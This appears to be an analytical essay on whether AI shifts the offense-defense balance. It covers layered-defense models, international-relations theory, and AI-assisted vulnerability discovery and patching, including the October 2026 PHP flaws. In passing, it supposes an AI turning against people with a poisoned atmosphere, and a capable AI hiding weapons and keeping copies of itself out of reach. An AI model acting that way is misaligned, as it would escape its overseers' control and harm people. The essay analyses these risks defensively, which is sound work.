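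A large enough swarm of defensive drones might fill the airspace around a target, which interceptors cannot do, because drones can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several intruders one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in swarm sizes to help attackers at first. They think it plausible but "far from certain" that further growth will eventually favor defenders. Their analysis assumes that the main defense against drones is other drones, so it applies less to guns or weapons that disable many drones at once.

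These scaling effects matter more with cheap robots and software than they did with armies, because technology changes the size of armies only slowly. A government that would need decades to double its number of soldiers can copy a program in seconds. Even without new weapons, AI can shift the advantage from one side to the other by changing the scale of the conflict.

### Layers of defense

Defenders rarely trust a single barrier. A company may protect its data with passwords, a firewall, restricted permissions and a system that looks for unusual behavior. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well such layers hold up when AI greatly increases the number of attempts. If each of n layers fails with probability p, one attempt gets through all of them with probability p^n. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

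1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Three layers that each stop 90 percent of attempts together stop 99.9 percent, the rate required in the example with a thousand groups. Over 1,000 attempts, however, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. A fourth layer reduces this chance to about 10 percent. The attacker can raise the chance back to 63 percent by making 10,000 attempts, and the defender can respond by adding a fifth layer.

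This race favors the defender, who adds one layer each time the attacker multiplies its attempts by ten. Even poor layers can work. In an example from Lohn, ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time keep the chance of a breach at one in a thousand against five attempts, and relatively few more layers are enough to repel millions of attempts. The number of layers is still limited, because each extra one can slow systems down and annoy users.

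The result depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose one attempt in a thousand gets through every layer at once by exploiting something they all share, such as an administrator's password or a common piece of software. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of a breach is then about 86 percent with three layers and 67 percent with four, and no number of layers can bring it below 63 percent. The defender would therefore gain more by removing the shared weakness than by adding another layer.

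A breach is less likely when the attempts are similar. Lohn observes that the copies of a computer worm typically all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they all try the same thing. If 1,000 attempts are identical, three good layers leave a 0.1 percent chance of a breach, compared with 63 percent if the attempts are independent. AI could increase the risk by making every attempt different.

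Attackers could also learn. Lohn models an attacker who, after beating a layer once, can beat it every time. If each attempt on a layer succeeds with probability p, the expected number of failed attempts before all n layers fall is n(1 − p)/p. That is only 27 for three layers that each stop 90 percent of attempts, and 36 for four. Each extra layer adds nine failed attempts, whereas without learning it would multiply the expected number of attempts by ten.

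Layers can still protect against such an attacker if they give the defender time to notice the attack. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected, an attacker who needs 27 attempts has about a 25 percent chance of finishing unseen. Lohn also considers 100,000 attackers facing 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, with the same chance of detection. The chance that any attacker succeeds is below 5 percent, and doubling the number of layers reduces it to around one in a hundred million. But Lohn assumes that the defender can repair every broken layer after catching an intruder, and that attackers do not share what they learn.

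### Defenses that lose their value

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, a flaw that the defender has found stays found. Other defenses wear out as attackers study them. A filter trained to recognize malicious messages, for example, becomes less useful once attackers use AI to write messages that it misses. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this effect into the chance of a breach:

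breach chance = q0·h(a) / [q0·h(a) + (1 − q0)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here q0 is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, a and d are the attacker's and defender's use of AI, and s is the quality of the defender's information. The attacker's AI increases the force of attacks through h(a), which starts at 1 and rises with a. It also reduces the value of each unit of defense through δ(a), which falls as a rises. Bono calls this loss of value the adversarial discount.

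Suppose q0 is 20 percent and the defender's AI makes δ·d·s equal to 9 before the attacker responds. The chance of a breach falls to 2.4 percent. If the attacker's AI then doubles the force of attacks, the chance rises to 4.8 percent. If it also destroys two thirds of the defense's value, the chance rises to 11 percent. The attacker can gain from destroying the defense's value only because the defender has invested, so a larger defense gives the attacker more reason to work on defeating it.

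This can reverse the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe found. In an example with invented curves that meet Bono's assumptions, h(a) is the square root of 1 + 0.1a, δ(a) is 1/(1 + 0.1a), s is 1, and both sides increase their AI in step. The chance of a breach falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent when each side has 17 units, then climbs to 8 percent at 100 units and 19 percent at 1,000. It climbs because the discount keeps the effective defense from exceeding 10, however much the defender adds, while the force of the attack keeps growing. If that force leveled off at double its starting value, the chance of a breach would settle near 4 percent.

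The models disagree about the first of Garfinkel and Dafoe's four conditions, that full coverage of a point nearly eliminates the attacker's success there. This assumption is reasonable when programmers have removed a flaw from the code, but poor when defenders rely on a detector that attackers can probe and retrain against. Defensive acceleration therefore has better prospects where it can remove weaknesses than where it can only recognize attacks. Defenders can also use AI to attack their own systems and find weaknesses early, but Bono argues that this only reduces the discount, because defenders must make every repair without breaking systems that people rely on.

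Spending can level off despite the discount. Bono proves that, in a continuous-time version of the model, the two sides converge on an equilibrium from any starting point if their best responses are bounded and there is only one equilibrium. Where the discount is steep, both sides spend heavily at that equilibrium, and an extra unit of attack has more effect than an extra unit of defense.

Bono's main result is that the effect of having more places to protect depends on whether a warning at one place helps the others. If it does not, and the defender's attention is spread thin, protection at each place falls toward zero as the number of places grows. If a warning anywhere improves detection everywhere, the number of places no longer affects the relative effectiveness of attack and defense. Shared warnings help less against the initial compromise of a common supplier, which spreads to customers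 automatically, but they can still help catch what the attacker does next.

No single organization sees enough attacks to collect all these warnings itself. Bono argues, without a formal proof, that organizations spend too much on private defenses that only divert attackers to easier victims, and too little on sharing what they know. If governments behave the same way, part of each state's defense spending will push attacks onto its neighbors, while the shared warning system that would protect them all will be underfunded.

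## Does a defensive advantage keep rivals at peace?

A state that is hard to conquer may still frighten its neighbors, who may then arm or attack. The success of defensive acceleration therefore depends on both how well defenses work and how governments react to them. Political scientists have argued about this for decades, most of them starting from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

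### Jervis's four worlds

A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors. Jervis argues that states can seldom protect themselves without threatening other states, a problem known as the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that large could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built a fleet to protect itself, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin.

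Jervis holds that the dilemma is milder when defense has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to hold territory than to take it. If one state adds 100 units to its forces and its neighbor can offset them with 50, the first state needs only 25 to offset those 50, and the arms race soon dies out. If offsetting 100 units took 150, the first state would need 225 to respond, and the race would speed up. A defensive advantage also removes the reason to strike first, since a government that fears an attack does better to wait behind its defenses. Jervis concludes that if the advantage is large and the states are roughly equal in size, aggression becomes almost impossible and anarchy "relatively unimportant". Supporters of defensive acceleration hope for something very close to this.

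The dilemma also depends on whether governments can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts with fixed guns cannot be used to invade another country, so a state that relied on them would pose little threat. If peaceful states buy only such weapons, they can recognize one another, and they have warning when a government starts buying other kinds. Jervis combines the two conditions into four possible worlds.

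| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races and strong pressure to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close, because its leaders believed in the offensive. | The security dilemma persists in a milder form, and careful states can all be fairly safe. Most of history resembles this world. |
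| **They look different** | Peaceful states can avoid alarming one another, but aggression can still succeed. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Defensive acceleration needs both conditions. If attack remains cheaper than defense, peaceful states can make their intentions plain and still lose a war. If defense is stronger but looks like preparation for an attack, governments may arm against a danger that does not exist. Jervis finds this second danger manageable because a rival's spending still gives some evidence of its intentions. But such a world would resemble most of history and have many wars, which is not good enough if one of them could ruin civilization.

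### Tools that serve both purposes

Even simple protective equipment can help an attacker. Jervis observes that criminals as well as police can use bulletproof vests, and that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses to cover the battlefield. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and they realized that France could not march into Germany. The forts would protect Germany from France while it put pressure on its eastern neighbors.

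AI tools are harder to classify as defensive or offensive. If a program finds software flaws, a government can use it to repair its own hospitals' computers or to break into another country's. A model that helps scientists design vaccines may also help someone design a pathogen. An inspector who examined the program, or counted the chips it runs on, could not tell which use the government intended.

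The products of these tools are often easier to classify. For Jervis, a purely defensive weapon keeps an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. A repaired program, an air filter and a spare transformer all meet this definition because they have no effect outside the place where they are installed. He also considers weapons that depend on surprise almost always offensive. A secret stock of software flaws fits this description because each flaw loses its value once the other side repairs it. Even though a government cannot prove that its AI is harmless, it could therefore reassure its rivals by disclosing the flaws it finds and sharing its vaccines. The rivals would still be unsure whether it had withheld anything.

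Protection can also look threatening where peace rests on deterrence, because a state that could shield its cities from retaliation could attack without fear. This is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile shields in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

### Does easy conquest cause war?

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) built Jervis's argument into a general theory, describing ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. For example, easy conquest tempts even moderate governments to expand, and it makes agreements fragile because a little cheating could be fatal. It also makes surprise attacks more rewarding. If a first strike could turn a 2-to-1 disadvantage in forces into a 2-to-1 advantage, it would decide the war if an attacker needs 1.5 to 1 to conquer, but achieve little if the attacker needs 3 to 1.

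Van Evera tested the theory on ancient China, the United States and Europe since 1789. In China, conquest became easier as mass infantry replaced chariots and armies acquired better siege engines. War became almost constant as the number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven in the late fifth and one in the late third. In Europe, the frequency of war matched leaders' beliefs about the offense-defense balance much more closely than it matched the balance itself. Between 1890 and 1918 the machine gun and barbed wire favored defenders, but Europe's generals and politicians thought conquest was easy and acted on that belief in 1914.

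If Van Evera is right, defenses keep the peace only when governments believe in them. This is a problem for defensive acceleration, because well-repaired software is harder to see than a fortress. Too much faith in defense can also do harm. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated the power of attack, so German expansion frightened them less and they did less to unite against it.

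Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, proposes that a strong offense can make leaders more cautious. When attack is strong, war is more likely to end in total victory or total defeat, and leaders who want to stay in power may avoid that gamble. He illustrates this with a state that values territory at the square root of the share it holds, so that losing everything matters more than winning everything. A war with equal chances of total victory and total defeat is worth 0.5 to this state, the same as holding a quarter of the territory for certain. If an even split is also possible, and all three outcomes are equally likely, the war is worth about 0.57, the same as holding about 32 percent for certain. Two such rivals could agree on any division that gives each at least 25 percent in the first case, but each needs at least 32 percent in the second, so the more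 decisive war leaves more room for a peaceful bargain. Hirshleifer's model, in which decisive fighting breaks anarchy down, does not include this kind of caution.

Fearon infers the balance between offense and defense from how wars were fought. He takes long wars with few decisive battles as a sign of strong defense, and short, decisive wars as a sign of strong offense. By this measure, defense was stronger from 1648 to 1789, when sieges were common, than from 1815 to 1913.

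| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths in those wars | 152,000 | 38,620 |
| Wars between great powers | 20 | 4 |
| Wars between great powers per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The period of stronger defense had more than three times as many great-power wars per year, the reverse of what Jervis's theory predicts. Fearon does find some evidence for the theory. The great powers have not fought a major war with one another since they acquired nuclear weapons, which make conquest very hard. Distance also generally helps the defender, and of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in a standard dataset, 59 involved neighbors or states less than 150 miles apart by water. But neighbors also have more to quarrel about, and wars between great powers had been growing rarer for centuries before 1945.

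Van Evera replies that Fearon's logic is sound but that very few policymakers on record treated a strong offense as a reason for caution. The two also classify the nineteenth century differently. Van Evera counts most of its peaceful decades as times of strong defense, partly because Britain stood ready to oppose an aggressor. Fearon objects that including diplomacy in the offense-defense balance comes close to saying that states avoid war when they act to avoid it. The historical record is therefore weak evidence, since the two scholars can count the same peace in support of opposite conclusions.

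Other critics doubt that technology by itself favors attack or defense. Stephen Biddle, in *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (2001), argues that battlefield results depend mainly on how armies use their weapons. Troops who disperse, take cover and keep reserves can survive enormous firepower, while troops with the same equipment and worse methods collapse. Keir Lieber, in *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), examined railroads, modern artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that beliefs about whether technology favored attack had little influence on decisions to go to war. These criticisms do not rule out a defensive advantage, but they do mean that inventing a protective technology is not enough, because governments also have to use it well and their rivals may adapt to it.

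Fearon's argument implies that an invention that makes war less harmful to both sides, such as better battlefield medicine or an effective missile defense, may make war more likely even if it doesn't change the balance between attack and defense, because each government has less to lose by fighting. Resilience measures such as backup power and stockpiled vaccines could have this effect. They would also save lives in any war that occurred, so the net result depends on how much more often governments would fight.

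A program that moved the world from a strong offensive advantage to a slight one could also leave states worse off until defense improved further. In the formal model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks with few arms. They do worse when offense has a large advantage, because war is likely, though wars tend to be small and short. They do worst in between, when they need heavy armament to deter an attack and the wars that do break out are long and destructive.

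### Two balances for every pair

Any two rivals have two offense-defense balances, one for each direction of attack, and strengthening one may do little for the other. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay from The Course Correct, argues that treating the balance as a single quantity, as the argument has so far, is the most important mistake people make about it.

The essay imagines two countries, Countryland and Nationplace. Nationplace is mountainous, so Countryland must spend 3 to attack for every 1 that Nationplace spends on defense. Countryland lies on an exposed plain, so Nationplace can attack it by spending 1 for every 6 that Countryland spends on defense. Written as the attacker's cost to the defender's, the balances are 3:1 and 1:6. The essay multiplies them to get a compound balance, an idea it takes from the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim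 Kaufmann:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

Because the product of the two ratios, 3:1 and 1:6, is below one, the essay concludes that both countries prefer attack to defense, even though Countryland's own attack is expensive. If Countryland builds walls that change the 1:6 ratio to 1:1, the product rises to 3:1 and both countries prefer defense.

Multiplying the ratios is justified only to tell whether any range of relative spending protects both countries. Such a range exists if the product is above one but not if it is below one. Suppose that each country has a single budget that it can use either to attack or to defend. Countryland can conquer Nationplace if it spends more than 3 times as much, and Nationplace can conquer Countryland unless Countryland spends at least 6 times as much. No level of spending makes both safe. If Countryland spends 4 times as much, for example, each can conquer the other,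 so whoever strikes first wins. Once the walls are up, Nationplace has to outspend Countryland to win, so both are safe whenever Countryland spends between 1 and 3 times as much as Nationplace.

But the product does not show what each country prefers. Suppose that Countryland would need 30 to attack and 12 to defend itself, while Nationplace would need 2 to attack and 10 to defend itself. The two balances are still 3:1 and 1:6, but only Nationplace would spend less on attack than on defense. A government also has to consider what it would gain from a war, which the ratios leave out. The ratios also hold only at a given scale of spending, since Garfinkel and Dafoe's models show that the advantage can shift between attack and defense as both budgets grow.

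The essay then adds a third country, Stateground, which has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons. It has never used them against Countryland because it fears that the disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland's new walls, built against another rival, make these weapons usable because they stop people from carrying the disease back across the border. The Course Correct concedes that this would not happen if enough people still crossed the border, and that Countryland might solve the problem by allying with Stateground. However, defenses other than walls could create the same danger. A state that could protect its own population from a disease would have less reason to fear releasing it, unless others had the same protection.

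The essay suggests describing the whole system by the geometric mean of its compound balances. If one balance is 3:1 and Countryland's balance with Stateground is 1:50, the mean is the square root of 3 × 0.02, or roughly 1:4. The essay presents this as only one possible rule, and it is hard to justify where a single attack could be catastrophic. Balances of 50:1 with one neighbor and 1:50 with another would average 1:1, but the first neighbor's weakness would not protect anyone from a biological attack by the second.

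### Has the balance ever changed much?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will upset the balance between attack and defense, because earlier technologies apparently did not. Deaths in war per person varied widely from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, though armies went from swords to airstrikes. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s without giving hackers or defenders a decisive lead. He suggests that attackers also need defense, since an invading army must hold the territory it captures and hackers need good security of their own. A technology that helps one activity more than the other may therefore not change much overall.

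In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen O'Keefe replies that a worldwide count of deaths does not measure the balance between any particular pair of states. A strong defense can even produce a long and bloody war, as it did in 1914. Changes in territory would be a better guide, and over the long run the most powerful states have come to control far more of it. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 percent of the world's land.

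O'Keefe also points out that a temporary advantage can be decisive. If an invader wipes out a society, that society gains nothing when the invader's neighbors later copy the invader's weapons. Tabarrok's point that attackers must also defend themselves may not hold for an AI that turned against people, since it could use weapons that do not threaten machines, such as a poisoned atmosphere.

The average has stayed stable, but the worst wars have also changed. O'Keefe notes that the record shows no wars before 1600 that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, but several per century afterward. A reader of his essay suggested an explanation other than deadlier weapons. By the reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 percent of the local population, but it hardly affected the world total because the rest of the world was not involved. The world wars killed a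 smaller share of the population in many countries at the same time. On this reading, the main change is that wars now reach more of the planet, which is the growth in violence interdependence that Deudney describes.

Tabarrok's evidence is a reasonable argument against assuming that every new technology will favor attackers. It is much weaker evidence about how likely a rare disaster is, because anyone who can look back over six centuries of records lives in a world where no such disaster has ended civilization.

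### The attacker's dilemma

Some security experts, including David Bianco, describe an "attacker's dilemma", in which an intruder must avoid notice at every stage while the defender needs to detect the intruder at only one. This reverses the experts' common saying that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once. If the consequences of getting caught are serious enough, attack can be a bad choice even where it is technically easy.

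The condition is simple to state. Let G be what the attacker gains if it escapes punishment, L what it loses if it does not, and q the chance that others detect and punish it. Attack does not pay when

q > G / (G + L)

If a plan would gain 10 if it succeeds and lose 90 if it is punished, a chance of punishment above 10 percent is enough to deter it. Large operations are also harder to hide. If each participant independently has a 3 percent chance of exposing the plan, the chance of exposure is 46 percent for a group of 20 and 95 percent for a group of 100. AI could weaken this protection by replacing many of the people who might talk.

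States can punish an attacker without relying on a hegemon. They can cut off trade, expel the attacker from shared institutions or retaliate together, much as people drop friends and business partners who cheat. The threat of punishment deters attacks, and better detection strengthens that deterrence.

However, the argument holds only if the victims survive and can still punish the attacker. A first strike might destroy their forces, or a much more capable AI might build new weapons where its rivals cannot see them and keep copies of itself out of reach. If the victims in the same example were certain to identify the attacker but had only a 10 percent chance of being able to respond, the chance of punishment would be 10 percent and the attacker would break even. Resilient defenses help by keeping more of the victims able to respond.

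## Can automated patching keep up with AI-assisted hacking?

Software is a good place to test defensive acceleration because AI already helps both attackers and defenders there, and some defenders publish their results. To close a flaw, a defender has to find it, confirm that it is dangerous, write a repair, test that the repair doesn't break anything, and install it on every affected machine. The patch gap is the time between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its repair on all those machines. An attacker has to find the flaw and learn to exploit it, but needs only one useful machine that still has it.

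The defender wins this race if

time to find the flaw + patch gap < attacker's time to find and exploit it

Suppose a developer would find a flaw after 300 days and an attacker would be ready to exploit it after 400. If the patch gap is 71 days, the defender finishes on day 371, with 29 days to spare. Now suppose AI makes both searches ten times faster but does not change the patch gap. The developer finds the flaw on day 30, the attacker is ready on day 40, and the defender finishes on day 101, which is 61 days too late. To be safe again, the defender would have to cut the patch gap below ten days. AI that speeds up both searches equally can therefore help the attacker, unless defenders also get faster at the later steps.

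### A contest for automatic repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to find out how much of this work AI could do alone. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that find and patch flaws in real programs written in C and Java. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in software totaling 54 million lines of code. Seven teams competed, and the scoring rewarded accurate reports and fast repairs.

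According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent. They patched 43, which is 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those they had found. A year earlier, in the semifinal, the systems had found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. (Some accounts of the final give 77 and 61 percent because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counted 70 planted flaws, a total that the agency later corrected.)

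The systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and cost about $152 per successful task. A task could be as small as proving that one flaw existed, so $152 is not the full price of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one system patched. The teams duplicated one another's work, so a single defender might pay much less.

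The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. They patched none of the six real flaws in C programs, although they did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. Six flaws are too few to prove much, but C matters a great deal because programmers have used it for decades to write operating systems and other basic software.

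After the final, the government offered the teams up to $10,000 for each important project they helped to secure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. The contest therefore gives good evidence that AI can speed up finding and confirming flaws and writing repairs. It gives much less evidence about installing those repairs, because teams could score without any hospital or ministry updating its machines.

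### More flaws than people can repair

In April 2026 Anthropic began a much larger search. It gave about 50 partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in widely used software before attackers had models of similar ability. By May 22 Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded that software security was now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them.

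The early repair counts support this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that by the same date Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had confirmed patches for 97, or about 6 percent. The rate was higher for the most serious flaws. In figures that longform.social republished, Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high or critical flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75, or 14 percent.

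Both rates are low partly because the program was only weeks old and many maintainers had just received their reports. But at 97 repairs a month, they would need more than fifteen months to repair the other 1,499 flaws, even if no more were reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. The ten thousand total findings include flaws that partners found in their own products and may have repaired themselves, so the Cloud Security Alliance is mistaken to also compare the 97 repairs with that total.

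Outsiders have had trouble checking the program's progress. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to understand why. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined the program's public ledger after five months. It considers AI very useful for finding flaws but found many discrepancies in the data. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates do not show when each finding became public, which makes it a poor source for measuring the patch gap.

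OpenAI designed its own program around the shortage of maintainers. It wrote in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that "discovery alone does not protect users", and it arranged for security engineers to review the AI's findings before passing them on. Its partner is the security firm Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's contest. Trail of Bits reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that dozens of its engineers spent the first week on the program and found hundreds of flaws in 19 projects. They also submitted 64 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that maintainers can accept or reject.

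In a later post about expanding its program, Anthropic similarly said it planned to gradually shift its support from finding flaws toward disclosing them, fixing them, and getting the patched software into use.

False alarms and duplicate reports add to the maintainers' work. Between July and mid-October 2026, the security team for PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, published 15 flaws. In the same period it worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, were duplicates or described problems it could not reproduce. AI helps the team sort reports, but a member of the small team must still read each one and try to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). Making flaws easier to find can therefore lengthen the patch gap if maintainers receive more reports than they can read.

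### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Two PHP flaws that mattered to much of the internet could each let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer saw the first signs of one of them in 2024, while repairing a different flaw. At the time, nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing websites, creating new weaknesses or requiring changes to many add-on programs. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this delay "a structural failure".

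AI made the danger clear two years later. The security firm Calif began an OpenAI-funded audit on July 30, 2026, and twelve days later reported a way to exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Google's security company Wiz reported it within the next two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI report the problem | 0 |
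| October 17 | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws | 67 |
| October 20 | Word of the flaws spreads online | 70 |
| October 21 | PHP's maintainers release the repairs | 71 |
| October 26 | A researcher has confirmed successful attacks on decoy servers | 76 |
| November 23 | SecurityWeek reports a related flaw | 104 |

Repairing the flaws took almost six times as long as finding them, even though it was the top priority for everyone working on security at the foundation, and some of them worked through weekends and around the clock. The flaws were in parts of PHP that handle nearly every request, so a bad repair could have broken a large share of the web. AI could suggest code, but people still had to decide which websites and add-ons they were willing to disrupt.

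The maintainers planned to release the repair on October 22 and keep the flaws secret until then, so that everyone could install it at once. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that rumors began two days before that date and that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, which people kept sharing after the firm deleted it. The foundation also accuses Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the repair in advance, of releasing it early. An early release would let attackers study the repair to learn about the flaws while most users were still waiting for it. The foundation moved its own release forward by a day.

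Some people may have known about the flaws even sooner. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded its first exploitation attempt four days before the release, and so before the rumors began. Somebody may have found the flaws independently, or the secret may have leaked earlier than the maintainers realized. Either way, the patch was late by the standard of the race described above, although the attempt may not have succeeded.

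Many site owners protected themselves by shutting down their sites. The cybersecurity agencies of Britain and the European Union advised organizations to take systems offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*), and companies and governments took down hundreds of websites. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) lists some Wikipedia services among those that were unavailable until their operators patched them. Taking a website offline protects it from this kind of attack, but its users lose access just as they would if an attacker had knocked it out.

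The expected disaster had not arrived by October 26. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a Dutch laboratory had by then recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 internet addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had also recorded 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack, but nobody had publicly confirmed a successful attack on a real organization.

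In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The outcome alone cannot settle this, because a prevented disaster looks much like one that was never going to happen. Wiz found that exploiting the flaws took an unusually complex series of steps, which gave defenders some natural protection. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* also describes how Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, and other companies worked on protections before the flaws became public. There is also evidence that the danger was real. Trail of Bits built, but has not released, an exploit that its chief executive says works against ordinary servers. Early discovery and preparation probably gave defenders useful time, but with little to spare.

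### Machines that never get the repair

For some operators, the patch gap continued after October 21. Operators spent that day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell that it had worked. Greig cites an analysis that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15 percent, were visibly running versions so old that PHP's maintainers no longer repair them. Only 85,000 had been running the newest versions available before the emergency. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

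The average patch gap can therefore be misleading. If 90 percent of 5 million machines get a patch within a day and the rest never do, a typical machine is exposed for less than a day, but an attacker still has 500,000 targets a year later. Automatic updates could shrink this number, as they already do for phones and web browsers. They work less well for hospital scanners and factory controllers, because the owner may need to test every change or the maker may have gone out of business.

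Large technology companies are much better placed than such owners, though even they need many people. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a recent effort to find and repair flaws in the company's own systems with its latest models. The company assigned more than 250 people to the work and treated it as an emergency. A town government with two computer technicians cannot do the same, but it may face attackers who have equally good AI. AI could thus make the best-defended organizations safer and the slowest ones easier to attack.

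Known flaws are often hard to exploit, which has given even slow organizations time to install patches. Michael Leland, a technology executive at the security company Island, told Sabin that this window "is rapidly closing". If AI can turn a published flaw into a working attack in hours, an organization that installs updates once a month will be exposed for most of that month.

### Detecting intruders

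Defenders do not have to fix every flaw if they can catch the people who exploit the remaining ones. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in 2026 that AI favors defense because it is better at detecting than at deceiving. Better detection would worsen the attacker's dilemma for intruders who want to steal secrets or prepare for sabotage, because they may have to pass for ordinary users for months.

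AI could help defenders by reducing false alarms, even if detectors get no better at recognizing intruders. Suppose a company's network records a million events a day, one of which belongs to an intruder. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and the company's staff will probably overlook the real one. If AI cuts the error rate to one in 100,000, the detector raises about ten false alarms a day, and the staff can investigate every alarm.

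The PHP emergency gives mixed evidence on this point. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that security companies noticed attempts early, and that several saw some before the patches came out. But most of these were crude attempts against large numbers of machines, which are the easiest to notice. Careful intruders are harder to trace. The security company Palo Alto Networks first linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, then withdrew the statement because it could not confirm how the intruder got in.

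The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, described in 2025 how AI may favor attackers over defenders. OpenAI warns that AI agents can now combine several weaknesses into one attack, and that large groups of agents could exploit flaws long before human-led teams can find and patch them. Detection helps only if a person or automated system acts before the damage is done. It should therefore help most against spying, which takes time, and least against an attack meant to destroy data within minutes.

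These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different attackers and defenders. AI may help a good security team catch a patient spy inside a bank. But a criminal who sends automated attacks to every old server on the internet can still profit from the servers that don't detect them.

### Buterin's claim about the long run

Vitalik Buterin expects defense to win in the end because developers will be able to use AI to find every flaw before they release a program. This would remove the patch gap, since the flaws would be fixed before anyone installed the program. Developers also have an advantage over attackers at this stage because they have the source code, can change it freely, and decide when it is ready. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero-days, an attacker gains nothing from further effort once the defender has found every flaw.

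The trend in finding flaws supports him. DARPA's contestants went from finding 37 percent of the planted flaws to finding 86 percent in a year, and the AI models of late 2026 are far stronger than those the contestants used. Calif used models that anyone could buy, and in twelve days it exposed a danger that people had missed for decades.

Calif is more cautious. According to Constantin, the firm said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model, and that no model can yet find every flaw from simple instructions. PHP's experience fits this view. The PHP Foundation had scanned the language with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but the full danger became clear only with the reports that began in August. In September, OpenAI was still finding new ways to attack the same underlying problem.

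Buterin's argument requires a developer to find only the flaws that attackers will be able to find while the program is in use, not every flaw. But people may use a program for twenty years, and attackers in its last years will have much better AI than the developer had at release. The developer can search again with each new model, but by then the program is on other people's machines, and each discovery starts a new patch gap. Buterin's argument works best for software that its makers can update quickly, or once AI is so good at finding flaws that a later model would find nothing more.

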